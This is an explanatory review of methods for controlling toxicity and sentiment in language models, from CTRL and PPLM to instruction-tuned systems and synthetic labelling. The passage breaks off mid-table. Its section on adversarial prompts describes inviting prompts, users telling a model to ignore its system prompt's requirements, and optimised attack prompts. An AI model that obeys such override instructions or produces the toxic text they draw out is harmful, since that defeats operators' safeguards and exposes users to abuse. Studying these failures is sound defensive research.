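# Controlling attributes such as toxicity and sentiment in instruction-tuned language models, and whether the control survives adversarial prompts

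## What attribute control means and the older ways of doing it

Attribute control is the task of making a language model produce text that has a requested property, or lacks an unwanted one, while the text stays fluent and on task. Most of the research concerns toxicity, sentiment and topic, with some work on formality and politeness. A language model writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats with the new word added to the text. (The real units are tokens, which are often pieces of words, but nothing here depends on the difference.)

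An attribute is a property of a whole text that a reader can judge, such as politeness. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), calls control over attributes "soft" control and control over format, length or particular words "hard" control. A short script can check whether a text has fewer than fifty words, but it can't check politeness by counting, so researchers train a second model, called an attribute classifier, to score texts for the attribute.

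Suppose someone gives a model the first half of a furious online comment about a parking scheme and asks for a polite ending. The ending has to be polite, read as normal English and continue the comment about the parking scheme. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. "Thank you, and have a lovely day", for example, is polite and fluent but has nothing to do with parking. Liang and colleagues give similar cases, such as answering an insult about somebody's child with "I can't answer", which avoids harm but doesn't help. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) includes all three requirements in its definition of the task: the continuation must flow naturally from the prompt, have the desired attribute and lack the undesired one.

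In symbols, let X be the prompt, c the requested attribute and Y the output. An uncontrolled model supplies P(Y | X), the probability of each possible output given the prompt. Attribute control needs P(Y | X, c), the probability given the prompt and the attribute together. Because the model writes word by word, this splits into a product:

P(Y | X, c) = P(y₁ | X, c) × P(y₂ | X, y₁, c) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂, c) × …

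A crude way to sample from this distribution is to generate outputs from P(Y | X) and discard those that lack the attribute. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that this works in principle but can be very inefficient in practice. If one in a thousand continuations of the parking comment is polite, the model must generate about a thousand drafts to get a polite one. Practical methods therefore introduce c earlier, and they differ mainly in where they introduce it.

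The simplest place to control an attribute is the prompt, but how well this works depends on the kind of model. Developers train a base model only to predict text, so it tends to continue in the style of its prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, often answered toxic prompts with toxic text, with toxicity probabilities sometimes above 98%. Instruction tuning trains a model further on instructions paired with responses that carry them out. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to a base model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using more than 60 existing datasets reworded as instructions. Some of the sentiment examples asked the model to write a new film review instead of judging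 an existing one, which is a simple form of attribute control.

After such training, the user can state c in the text of X by appending a request to the prompt. The model then samples from P(Y | X′), where X′ is the extended prompt. Nothing else in the procedure changes. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked for positive sentiment with the sentence "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment". But because the request is now ordinary text, the rest of the prompt can work against it.

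### Control before instruction tuning

The earliest of the well-known methods put c in front of the text as a special symbol. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, and began each training sequence with a control token (their term is "control code") that marked its source. The user supplies the token at generation time. When the opening was "A knife", the token for horror stories led to a scene with a scream and a spider, and the token for product reviews led to praise for a tool that does its job well. A star rating after the review token sets the sentiment. The model learns P(Y | X, c) directly, but the developers must fix the tokens before an expensive training run. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, add that control tokens are less useful for specifying what to avoid, and that the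 outputs tend to resemble the token's source. A test by Liu and colleagues supports this. On neutral openings from general web pages, CTRL with a five-star review token produced positive text 62% of the time, against 50% for GPT-2, a base model with no control.

Gradient steering avoids the retraining. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) leaves GPT-2 unchanged and attaches a tiny attribute classifier to its internal activations, the numbers through which earlier words influence later ones. Before each new word, PPLM computes the direction in which a small change to those activations would most raise the classifier's score, then shifts them slightly in that direction, repeating the process three to ten times. Unchecked, this soon produces unnatural text that scores well, so PPLM penalises departures from the original model's probabilities and blends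 the altered probabilities with the original ones. Setting the steering strength to zero restores plain GPT-2. Human judges found the requested sentiment in 19% of plain GPT-2's outputs and 40% of the steered ones. Drawing several steered samples and keeping the one with the best classifier score raised the figure to 74%. The repeated computation makes PPLM slow. In a comparison by Krause and colleagues, it took 3.1 seconds per token, while the unsteered model took 0.06.

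A third family of methods leaves the activations alone and changes only the probabilities that come out at the end. This is decoding-time control in its purest form, and one formula covers most of it:

P(next word | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × (classifier score)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. The score estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute if this word comes next, and the power α sets the strength of control. The classifier has no effect when α = 0. When α = 1 and the score is accurate, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information, and gives exactly the target distribution.

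Take a vocabulary of two words. The comment so far reads "Your argument is", and the next word must be "mistaken" or "idiotic".

| | "mistaken" | "idiotic" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Classifier score for politeness | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product with α = 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Rescaled | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Product with α = 2 | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Rescaled | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With α = 1, the probability of "mistaken" rises from one in five to about two in three, and with α = 2 it rises to nineteen in twenty. If the comment has instead been abusive from its first line, so that the language model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.99, the same classifier raises "mistaken" to only 8% with α = 1, 45% with α = 2 and 88% with α = 3. A setting that works on a calm prompt can therefore fail on an abusive one, even though the classifier is just as good.

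Raising α everywhere can make the text less fluent. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, many of them polite but most of them wrong for the sentence, and with a high power the classifier's scores can outweigh the language model's probabilities for which words fit. Liu and colleagues, who used a power of 3.2 for sentiment, recorded a rise in perplexity from 29 to 46. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and higher values usually go with less fluent writing. Krause and colleagues also used a power above 1. Yang and Klein say they could easily strengthen their control, but they choose not to because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

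The three best-known versions differ in where the score comes from. FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, trains a classifier on unfinished text. They cut each training example after every word and give every fragment the finished text's label, so the classifier learns to predict how a text will turn out. This gives the method some foresight. In a test on rhyming couplets, a line had to end at the tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear", and the system wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on that syllable. FUDGE can still fail because the classifier is approximate and the method scores only the 200 most likely words at each step.

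Krause and colleagues designed GeDi for speed. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate word, or at least 20,000 runs per step. GeDi runs a small model with control tokens twice, once with the token for the desired attribute and once with the token for its opposite. Comparing the two sets of probabilities gives a score for every word at once, and generation took 0.095 seconds a token, over thirty times faster than PPLM. The comparison also largely cancels biases that both runs share, such as the high probability that a small model trained on film reviews assigns to words like "cinematic" whatever the sentiment.

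DExperts replaces the classifier with two language models, an "expert" that Liu and colleagues trained on text with the desired attribute and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the undesired one. The score is the expert's probability for a word divided by the anti-expert's. Small experts can steer a much larger model, and about 650 toxic comments were enough training data to bring toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. With the full data, the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%. Figures like these deserve some caution. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) re-tested CTRL, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and eight other systems on sentiment, topic and keyword control under equal conditions and got mostly worse results than the original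 papers reported.

### What instruction tuning offered instead

In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) list four familiar problems with decoding-time control: altering the probabilities can lower text quality, the extra computation can slow generation, the methods work poorly with new attributes or combinations, and each addition may require another classifier. They instead trained the model on attribute requests in plain language and then generated text in the ordinary way. A user can ask for a polite ending by writing "make it polite", and can combine attributes by writing "make it polite and formal". Nobody has to choose α, and if the model generalises from the requests it was trained on, new attributes don't need a classifier.

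A decoding-time method applies its score at every word, whatever the prompt contains, but an instruction-tuned model relies only on its training to treat one sentence of the prompt as a requirement on everything it writes. That training seems to be enough for common attributes, and Ashok and Póczos found that plain requests beat the older methods on most of their tasks. However, their prompts contained nothing designed to defeat the request.

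### Three kinds of adversarial prompt

An adversarial prompt pushes against the requested attribute, whether or not anyone intends harm. The pressure can take three forms.

An inviting prompt, such as the furious parking comment, draws the model towards the unwanted attribute through its content or through the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the model reads along with the user's message). Liu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind by asking for positive continuations of openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively. DExperts produced positive text 36% of the time on these openings, compared with 94% on neutral ones, so the control still had some effect but failed more often than it worked. Instruction-tuned models have the same difficulty. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave such models toxic openings to continue, and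 a system prompt that forbade toxicity lowered the average toxicity score only from 17.7% to 13.5%.

A contrary instruction tells the model to ignore or reverse an attribute request made elsewhere. For example, an operator's system prompt may require politeness, and the user may tell the model to disregard that requirement. The text around the contrary instruction may be mild.

An optimised prompt comes from an automated search for text that makes the control fail. It may look like nonsense, and it need not contain any invitation or contradiction that a reader would recognise.

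Resistance to one of these is weak evidence of resistance to another, because they act on different parts of the process. An inviting prompt leaves the request intact but makes acceptable words less probable, as in the example with "idiotic" at 0.99, so a stronger push toward acceptable words can overcome it. A contrary instruction targets the request itself, which matters much more when the request is a sentence in the prompt than when the control sits outside the text. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a written prohibition with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken an attribute. The prohibition suppressed a concept better when user messages merely drew it out, but the steering vector worked better when users told the model to ignore the system prompt.

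Optimised prompts can also make a control look stronger than it is. Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on openings that a search had found to provoke toxic text from GPT-2, and the toxic share fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary openings, each the name of an ethnic or religious group, the share went from 10% to 6%, from 12% to 4%, and from 8% to 10%. The last change may be noise, but all three are much smaller than the fall on the optimised openings. One likely reason is that an optimised prompt depends on fine details of the model that the search attacked, and PPLM disturbs those details at every word. A new search against the steered model would have been a harder test.

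## Turning labelled text into instructions with templates

To train a model to follow attribute requests, developers need pairs of a request and a text that satisfies it. The web has many polite sentences, but hardly any are paired with a request for politeness, and paying people to write millions of such requests would be slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues' system, InstructCTG, instead takes an existing sentence, uses rules and classifiers to infer which requests it would satisfy, and puts one or more of those requests in front of it. This is a form of weak supervision, since the rules and classifiers produce labels inexpensively but get some of them wrong.

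### From a web sentence to a training pair

Most of the sentences come from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Suppose one of them is "The new parking machines are wonderful, and everybody at the council was so kind." A word counter counts 14 words. A part-of-speech tagger (a program that marks nouns, verbs and so on) picks out possible keywords, such as "machine" and "council". A sentiment classifier labels the sentence positive.

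Zhou and colleagues call each of these findings a constraint and sort the constraints into five categories. Keywords, grammatical structure and length are hard constraints. The attributes fall into the other two categories, semantic and style. Semantic constraints cover topic, sentiment and political slant, and style constraints cover formality, politeness, humour, bias, simplicity and toxicity. Each category has a million training pairs.

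Templates then express the constraint as an instruction. Two sentiment templates produce "Write something with positive sentiment" and "Write something positive", and a formality template produces "Write something in an informal tone". Each training pair consists of the instruction and the original sentence, unchanged, so the model always trains on human-written text.

A further million examples combine two to five constraints, joined with "and". The parking sentence might get "Write something positive and with 10 to 15 words". Since the constraints all come from one real sentence, they can't contradict each other. A later system, *MDP-GRPO* (2026), adds one to six templated constraints to existing instructions without starting from a finished text, so it needs compatibility rules to prevent clashes such as opposite demands about capital letters.

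Half of the training examples also include five demonstrations, each pairing a constraint with a text that meets it. The rest have only the instruction, so the model learns to work with or without demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues tried one, two, five and ten demonstrations and found five a reasonable compromise between performance and efficiency.

They then fine-tuned T0-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters that its developers had already instruction-tuned on many language tasks. The training used the ordinary next-word loss. If I is the instruction, with any demonstrations, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the words of the original sentence, then

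loss = −[log P(y₁ | I) + log P(y₂ | I, y₁) + log P(y₃ | I, y₁, y₂) + …]

The loss is small when the model gives each actual word a high probability. It does not measure sentiment or politeness. The instruction affects the model only because it helps predict the sentence. For example, "wonderful" is more likely after "Write something positive" than without that instruction. CTRL learned its control tokens in the same way, but here the request is in a language the model already knows.

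To use the trained model, a person writes an instruction and generates text with a standard method such as beam search, which extends several promising drafts at once and returns one with a high probability.

### Labels for sentiment

A classifier trained only on product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" must assign one of those labels even to "The office opens at nine". Zhou and colleagues added a neutral label and trained RoBERTa, a standard text classification model, on positive and negative sentences from Amazon reviews and neutral sentences from C4. A simpler two-way classifier had already filtered out C4 sentences with evident sentiment.

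They set the proportions at 90% random web sentences, 5% positive and 5% negative, to imitate the web, where most sentences express no sentiment. This makes the classifier less likely to label a sentence positive or negative. Suppose a kind of sentence is twenty times as common among positive reviews as among neutral web sentences, and never occurs among negative reviews. A classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and neutral sentences should give it a 20/21, or 95%, probability of being positive. With eighteen neutral sentences for every positive one, the odds fall to 20 to 18 and the probability to 53%. The team then ran the classifier on fresh C4 sentences and kept only those it labelled positive or negative with high confidence, which would exclude a borderline sentence like this one.

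The positive and negative examples were all reviews and the neutral ones were mostly something else, so the classifier could do well partly by recognising what a review sounds like. The samples that Zhou and colleagues print are consistent with this. Their example of a positive training text praises a restaurant's portions, and the trained model, when asked for negative sentiment, complained about a boring article. A couple of samples are too few to be sure, but a model trained this way may have learned to write positive and negative reviews better than it learned to write other things, such as an encouraging letter.

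### Labels for toxicity

For toxicity, the team borrowed a cruder method from *Towards A Friendly Online Community* by Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020), who wanted to remove swearing from online comments. Tran and colleagues compiled a list of 1,580 words and labelled a sentence "offensive" if it contained any of them and "non-offensive" if it didn't. Comments from two contentious political forums on Reddit yielded 350,000 offensive sentences, about 5% of the total, and 7 million non-offensive ones. They say that they address profanity, not hateful content in general.

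Zhou and colleagues collected C4 sentences in this way, so they labelled them by vocabulary. "People who support this scheme should be driven out of town" counts as inoffensive, while a delighted restaurant review with one swear word counts as offensive. More data doesn't help, because the rule consistently mislabels the same kinds of sentence.

C4 is also an odd place to look for offensive sentences. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), its makers had already removed every page that contained a word from a different list of bad words. If the team used the standard version of C4, their offensive examples could contain only bad words missing from that list. The measured share of toxic documents in C4 also depends heavily on the detection method. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a third word list flagged 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a classifier that counted a document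 as toxic if any single sentence was toxic flagged 5.75%.

### Rare attributes and false alarms

A good toxicity classifier could recognise abuse that contains no swearing, but it has its own problems when abuse is rare. In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 sentences, 2% might be toxic, which is a realistic rate. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) put toxic content at 2.1% to 4.1% of the web collections it examined, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that 2.1% of the documents in one collection and 4.3% in another scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for toxicity.

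Now suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic sentences and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. It finds 1,800 of the 2,000 toxic sentences. It also flags 2% of the 98,000 harmless sentences, which is another 1,960. Of the 3,760 sentences labelled toxic, only 48% are toxic. In general, if b is the share of toxic sentences in the batch, r the share of them that the classifier catches and f its false alarm rate, then

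share of "toxic" labels that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If half the sentences were toxic, 98% of the same classifier's toxic labels would be correct. A classifier can therefore score well on a balanced test set even when most of its toxic labels on web text are wrong.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold that accepts only sentences with very high scores. The error rates in the second and third rows below are also invented.

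| Threshold | Toxic sentences kept | Harmless sentences kept | Share of labels that are right | Toxic sentences discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 90%, false alarms 2%) | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% | 200 |
| Strict (catches 60%, false alarms 0.2%) | 1,200 | 196 | 86% | 800 |
| Very strict (catches 30%, false alarms 0.02%) | 600 | 20 | 97% | 1,400 |

Web text is plentiful, so the number of sentences lost to a strict toxicity threshold hardly matters. Developers would need to search about 7 million sentences to collect 100,000 labelled toxic, compared with 2.7 million under the loose threshold. The skew in which sentences are lost matters more. Sarcasm and coded insults tend to get middling scores, so the strict threshold leaves mainly crude abuse, and a model trained on those examples learns to treat toxicity as mainly crude abuse.

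A stricter threshold sometimes doesn't clean up the labels. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech detectors on a representative day of Twitter posts and found many false alarms and many misses. Posts that were offensive but not hateful outnumbered hate speech, and the more they outnumbered it, the larger their share of the highest scores. Raising a threshold can't remove errors at the very top of the scale. Classifiers also don't always catch 90% of toxic text. Mendu and colleagues found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught 51% of the toxic pages in a set of web pages labelled by experts.

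A model trained on wrong labels learns their errors. The next-word loss is lowest when the model's outputs after an instruction have the same distribution as the training texts after that instruction. A perfectly trained model that learned "write something toxic" from the loose labels would therefore write toxic text 48% of the time with ordinary sampling. Beam search favours the most probable outputs, so it would change this figure, but in an unpredictable direction.

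The labels are much more accurate for instructions to avoid toxicity. The loose threshold leaves 96,240 sentences unflagged, and only 200 of them, or 0.2%, are toxic. However, almost every sentence on the web counts as inoffensive, so the templates put the instruction "avoid offensive language" before more or less ordinary text. The instruction gives the model very little help in predicting that text, so training does very little to teach the model to follow it. A stricter threshold also makes the inoffensive group slightly less accurate, because the 800 toxic sentences that fall below it are now labelled inoffensive. Developers can avoid this by leaving sentences with middling scores out of both groups, as the confidence filter does for the sentiment labels.

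*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested how well training tolerates wrong labels by reversing some of them while training three models to judge the sentiment of reviews. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.7 points with 20% of labels wrong, and by 9 to 37 points with 40% wrong. These models only had to name the sentiment, which they can do if the right label is more common than the wrong one. A model that writes text by sampling also reproduces the less common pattern some of the time, so it probably tolerates fewer wrong labels. The reversals were also random, whereas a word list or a classifier makes mistakes on particular kinds of sentence. The paper cites earlier work in which a text classifier coped with artificial noise but did much worse with realistic noise.

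### How well the trained model obeyed

On constraints that appeared in training, InstructCTG reached a control accuracy of 88.2% for the semantic category and 90.6% for style. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two methods that refine text over many rounds, guided by a classifier's score. COLD, which repeatedly adjusts a whole draft, reached 80.9% and 82.3%. Diffusion-LM, which gradually turns random noise into text, reached 82.8% and 85.9%. InstructCTG also produced more fluent text, with a perplexity of 12 to 13 compared with 31 to 43 for the other two methods, and was more than thirty times as fast as either.

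The comparison with COLD isn't quite even, because COLD needs a different type of model and ran on GPT-J. The comparison with Diffusion-LM is fairer, because Diffusion-LM started from T0-11B's parameters and trained on the same text. This version did substantially better than one built to the original specification. The closest result came from T0-11B itself, fine-tuned separately on each type of constraint, which reached 85.1% and 87.6%. Training on all the constraints together, with the rest of the InstructCTG method, therefore added about three points.

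T0-11B could already follow instructions before this training, so its original scores are needed to measure the improvement. Zhou and colleagues report one only for length. The original model met 65% of length requests, and a version of InstructCTG trained on everything except length met 82%, or 88% with demonstrations. The size of the improvement on sentiment and toxicity is therefore unknown.

The scores also depend on the classifier that grades the outputs. A RoBERTa classifier labelled the sentiment examples, and a RoBERTa classifier judged the outputs. If the same classifier did both jobs for the earlier model that writes toxic text 48% of the time, that model could score close to 100%, because it learned to imitate only sentences that the classifier had called toxic. Zhou and colleagues don't say that they used one classifier for both jobs, but two classifiers of the same design, trained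 on similar data, are likely to share many mistakes. The accuracies of 88% and 91% are best read as agreement with a classifier, which may be higher than agreement with a human reader.

### Why it helps to put the request into words

Zhou and colleagues kept three constraints out of training: political slant from the semantic category, and humour and politeness from style. They then prompted the trained model to follow them, with a few demonstrations but no further training. They also retrained the system several times with one component missing. The figures are control accuracy in per cent.

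| | Semantic, trained | Style, trained | Semantic, held out | Style, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.2 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| Raw codes instead of words | 85.5 | 88.4 | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| No demonstrations | 87.8 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| One template per constraint | 84.7 | 90.2 | 82.7 | 86.5 |

The full system did almost as well on the held-out constraints as versions of T0-11B trained specifically on them, which reached 84.7% and 88.1%. Leaving the constraints as raw codes lowered accuracy by only two or three points on the trained constraints, but by 16 and 22 points on the held-out ones.

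With enough training examples, a model can learn what any symbol stands for, so a code works nearly as well as a phrase. If a code never appeared in training, the model can infer its meaning only from the demonstrations. The word "polite", however, appeared many times in the pretraining text, so fine-tuning on other attributes only has to teach the model that an adjective after "Write something" describes the text to be written.

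In the table, demonstrations added about four points on the held-out constraints, much less than the wording did. The model still reached 79.8% and 83.1% from the description alone. Three attributes are a small sample, though, and none of them is toxicity.

An earlier experiment found the same pattern, but with a weaker result. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 to write news items and reviews, using either special symbols or plain-language commands. The two formats performed similarly on attributes from training, with 90.7% for symbols and 93.3% for commands on news topics, and 64.4% and 63.7% on five levels of sentiment. When they removed one of four news topics from training and then asked for it in words, the model produced it 22% of the time, compared with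 1% when given no request and 97% for the other topics. Adding news data with other topic labels raised the 22% to 45%.

InstructCTG's much better transfer may have several causes. T0-11B is almost ninety times the size of the small GPT-2, had already been instruction-tuned, and was given demonstrations. The political slant test was probably also easier, since a model choosing between only two slants can be right about half the time by chance. Still, both experiments suggest that plain language helps with new attributes to the extent that the model has already learned what the words mean.

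### How many templates are enough

Judging by the last row of the table, using several templates helped little. It added less than a point in three of the four columns and 3.5 points in the fourth, trained semantic constraints. That larger gain is odd, because varied templates ought to help more with unfamiliar requests than with familiar ones. Zhou and colleagues call the overall gain marginal.

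However, their test was mild. For constraints from training, they describe requesting the attribute with the existing templates, so the model was tested on wordings it had already seen in training. Users don't know the templates, and critics of the method have objected that fixed templates can't cover the many ways people phrase a request.

Zhang and colleagues trained some models on 20 handwritten templates and others on 40. For a third group, they generated a large variety of commands with a grammar, a set of rules that chooses a sentence frame and then fills each slot from a list of alternatives. For example, "very negative" could become "terrible". They then tested all the models on 20 new wordings.

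When tested on commands with unfamiliar wording, the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 38.9% on five levels of sentiment after training on 20 templates, 39.8% after 40, and 44.3% after training on the grammar. The grammar-trained model had scored 63.7% on commands from the grammar itself, so unfamiliar wording lowered its score by about 20 points. A version of FUDGE whose classifier read the commands benefited more from varied training, with accuracy rising from 36.4% with 20 templates to 53.8% with 40 and 68.7% with the grammar. Unfamiliar wording had little effect on news topics, which are easier to tell apart, and every model scored above 92% on them.

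Large models are probably less sensitive to rewording than the small GPT-2, but it still affects them. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, Sadrieh trained four larger models on several phrasings of each task. This raised average accuracy but didn't reliably stop the answer to a particular example from changing with the phrasing. On average, 54% of the variation came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A wording that worked for one example failed for another, and one wording was seldom the best or worst for every example.

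Sadrieh found that this is partly because different phrasings pull the training in different directions. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings would have caused opposite adjustments, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Methods that resolved these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models. The thesis doesn't study attribute control specifically, but if the finding carries over, a model with 90% control accuracy may fail on different prompts when the wording changes.

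Later projects have taken templates in two directions, one of which is to use many more of them. *FineInstructions* (2026) assembled about 18 million templates and matched them to existing documents. From one large collection it produced roughly 1.08 billion instructions with 4.3 million different templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. It makes little sense to call that many templates a fixed set of wordings, but they cover tasks of every kind, and few of them may concern attributes.

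The other approach is to use constraints that a program can verify. All 26 constraint types in *MDP-GRPO* have exact checks, which removes the label noise but also excludes sentiment and toxicity. *VerIF* (2025) also includes constraints that code can't check. Like InstructCTG, it starts from finished texts and works out which constraints they meet. Code extracts the length and keyword constraints, and a language model infers those on style and content, for which InstructCTG used classifiers.

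### Toxicity requests and resistance to pressure

Toxicity was one of about half a dozen styles in InstructCTG that shared a million pairs equally, so it accounted for perhaps 4% of the single-constraint examples. The style score of 90.6% is an average, with no separate figure for toxicity, so a model could fail on toxicity fairly often without lowering it much.

The training data also paired offensive sentences with instructions to be offensive, just as it paired inoffensive ones with instructions not to be, and the next-word loss treats the two alike. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that malicious users could ask the model for toxic or biased text. They report no test of how the model responds when part of the prompt works against the requested attribute.

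In the main experiments, nothing in the prompt could have conflicted with the instruction, because the prompt contained only the instruction and, usually, some demonstrations that agreed with it. Zhou and colleagues also ran two tasks with other text in the prompt, paraphrasing a question and writing a question about a passage. The model met the constraint about 96% of the time in both, but the constraints were keywords, so these tasks didn't test whether it could, for example, paraphrase an insult politely.

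The way the pipeline makes its pairs gives some reason to expect trouble with such a request. Each label describes a whole text, so apart from labelling errors, the instruction is true of everything that follows it, and the demonstrations show the same attribute. The basic recipe produces no examples like the furious parking comment, in which the earlier text conflicts with the instruction.

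## Training data written or labelled by language models

InstructCTG's templates can only describe existing text. If the web contains few polite endings to angry comments, the templates can't supply more. A language model can write one on request, and the developer can then store the comment, the request and the ending together as a training example. Researchers use the term synthetic data for examples that a language model has written, rewritten or labelled.

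Some developers now train models almost entirely on data generated by language models. *It's All Training* (2026) presents models trained on a fully synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, built from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The dataset includes instructions with their responses, so the models needed no separate instruction tuning.

### From a few seeds to thousands of examples

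The usual method for generating instructions comes from Self-Instruct (2022). It starts with a small pool of human-written instructions. Given a few of these as examples, a language model writes new ones. A filter discards any that are too similar to existing instructions, and the rest join the pool for the next round. A model then writes a response to each instruction.

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe to survey questions on six political topics. GPT-4 read five instructions at a time and wrote twenty more, and the filter rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped with an existing one by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. On immigration, 37 seeds grew into 1,042 instructions. Because the filter compares wording, two instructions with the same meaning but different wording can both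 pass.

Responses written by a language model don't always have the attribute that the developer requested. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to each instruction. An annotator read 180 of these responses and found that 24 (13%) seemed neutral.

*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested 10,000 model-written course reviews as training data for models that judge sentiment. Filtering out reviews that didn't match their labels reduced errors on real student feedback, while training on the worst-matched reviews made performance collapse. Models trained only on synthetic reviews reached about 52% of the performance of a model trained on real ones. Training on synthetic reviews first and real ones afterwards did as well as training on real reviews alone, or slightly better. *One Model Is Not a Crowd*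 (2026) studied emotion recognition in online comments and found that training on a small human dataset plus model-written comments worked nearly as well as training on a full human dataset. Both results suggest that synthetic data works better as a supplement to real data than as a replacement, although these models only had to recognise an attribute, not write text that has it.

### Labelling a model's own answers

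Ashok and Póczos use a language model mainly as a labeller. Their algorithm needs the target model, a second model that can follow a labelling instruction, prompts like those the target model will receive, and a plain description of the attribute. It can also use a few labelled examples.

1. Take a prompt, p, from the set.
2. Let the model to be controlled write an output, o, in its ordinary way.
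3. Store the pair (p, o), and repeat until every prompt has an output.
4. Turn the description and any examples into a labelling prompt, c.
5. Give c and o to the second model, which returns a label, ŷ.
6. Store (p, o, ŷ), and repeat until every output has a label.

A second language model can label a chatbot's answers for an attribute, and the labelled answers can train a classifier that guides generation in a method such as FUDGE. For example, if a council wants its parking chatbot to be polite, the chatbot answers a few thousand real complaints, the second model labels each answer as polite or impolite, and the classifier learns from those labelled answers.

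This removes domain shift, a mismatch that Ashok and Póczos find in most earlier work. Researchers often train a sentiment classifier on film reviews and then use it to judge chat or news, but "predictable" is a criticism of a film and might be praise for a parking charge. The algorithm also takes the proportion of toxic training examples from the model's own outputs. Almost all research on avoiding toxicity uses classifiers trained on one collection of online comments, in which fewer than 15% of the examples are toxic, and a model in a hostile setting may produce toxic text more often than that.

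Using language models to write or label training data also lets developers control attributes for which no dataset exists. Ashok and Póczos suggest examples such as text that a five-year-old could understand and text in the style of a British rapper. A developer can also redefine "toxic" without paying people to relabel thousands of comments.

The classifier inherits the labelling model's errors. Ashok and Póczos say the procedure works provided the labelling model can classify the examples "reasonably well". If toxic answers are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most of the labelling model's "toxic" labels wrong, as can happen with web text.

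Step 5 also causes errors by giving the labelling model the output without the prompt. "You're absolutely right" looks polite on its own, but not as a reply to someone who has just called all traffic wardens vermin.

The training data can also stop matching the prompts and answers that occur in use. The classifier learns from the uncontrolled model's answers, and control changes how the model answers. An adversarial user may also write prompts quite unlike those in the training set. The algorithm could include hostile prompts, but only if the developer thinks of them in advance.

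### Several attributes at once

A request for a negative but civil review of a football match involves sentiment, toxicity and topic. Developers usually combine separate datasets, one for each attribute. *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in this approach.

Attributes overlap in existing datasets. Negative film reviews contain sarcasm and other material that counts as toxic, so a model that learns "negative" from them may also learn to be rude. The labels are also coarse. A popular news dataset has only four topics, one of which is "World". Each dataset also covers a narrow range of text, such as film reviews for sentiment.

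The team used GPT-3.5 to address each fault:

- **Cross-labelling** gives a text labels for the other attributes, so that a news item also gets a sentiment label and a film review also gets a toxicity label.
- **Detailed labelling** replaces a broad label with a specific one, such as "disappointed" for "negative".
- **Rewriting** takes a text from one dataset and gives it an attribute from another, for example by turning a film review into business news.

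GPT-3.5 could decline to label a text. The team ran each cross-labelling prompt three times and kept only consistent answers. They also discarded the half of the rewrites most similar to the originals, because the model sometimes copied its input, and they discarded the least similar tenth.

Repeating a prompt catches random errors but not consistent ones. The labelling prompt offered no neutral label and instructed GPT-3.5 to choose "positive" or "negative" if it could. GPT-3.5 left only about 10% of the news items without a sentiment label, although a lot of news is neutral. One item in the prompt reports that two baseball players hit home runs off a pitcher, which is good or bad news depending on the team.

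The team then turned the labels into instructions and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Every version of the training set had 45,000 examples. In the full version, 7,500 synthetic examples replaced general instruction data. The table gives control accuracy in per cent, as measured by classifiers.

| Training data | All three attributes | Sentiment | Topic | Toxicity |
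|---|---|---|---|---|
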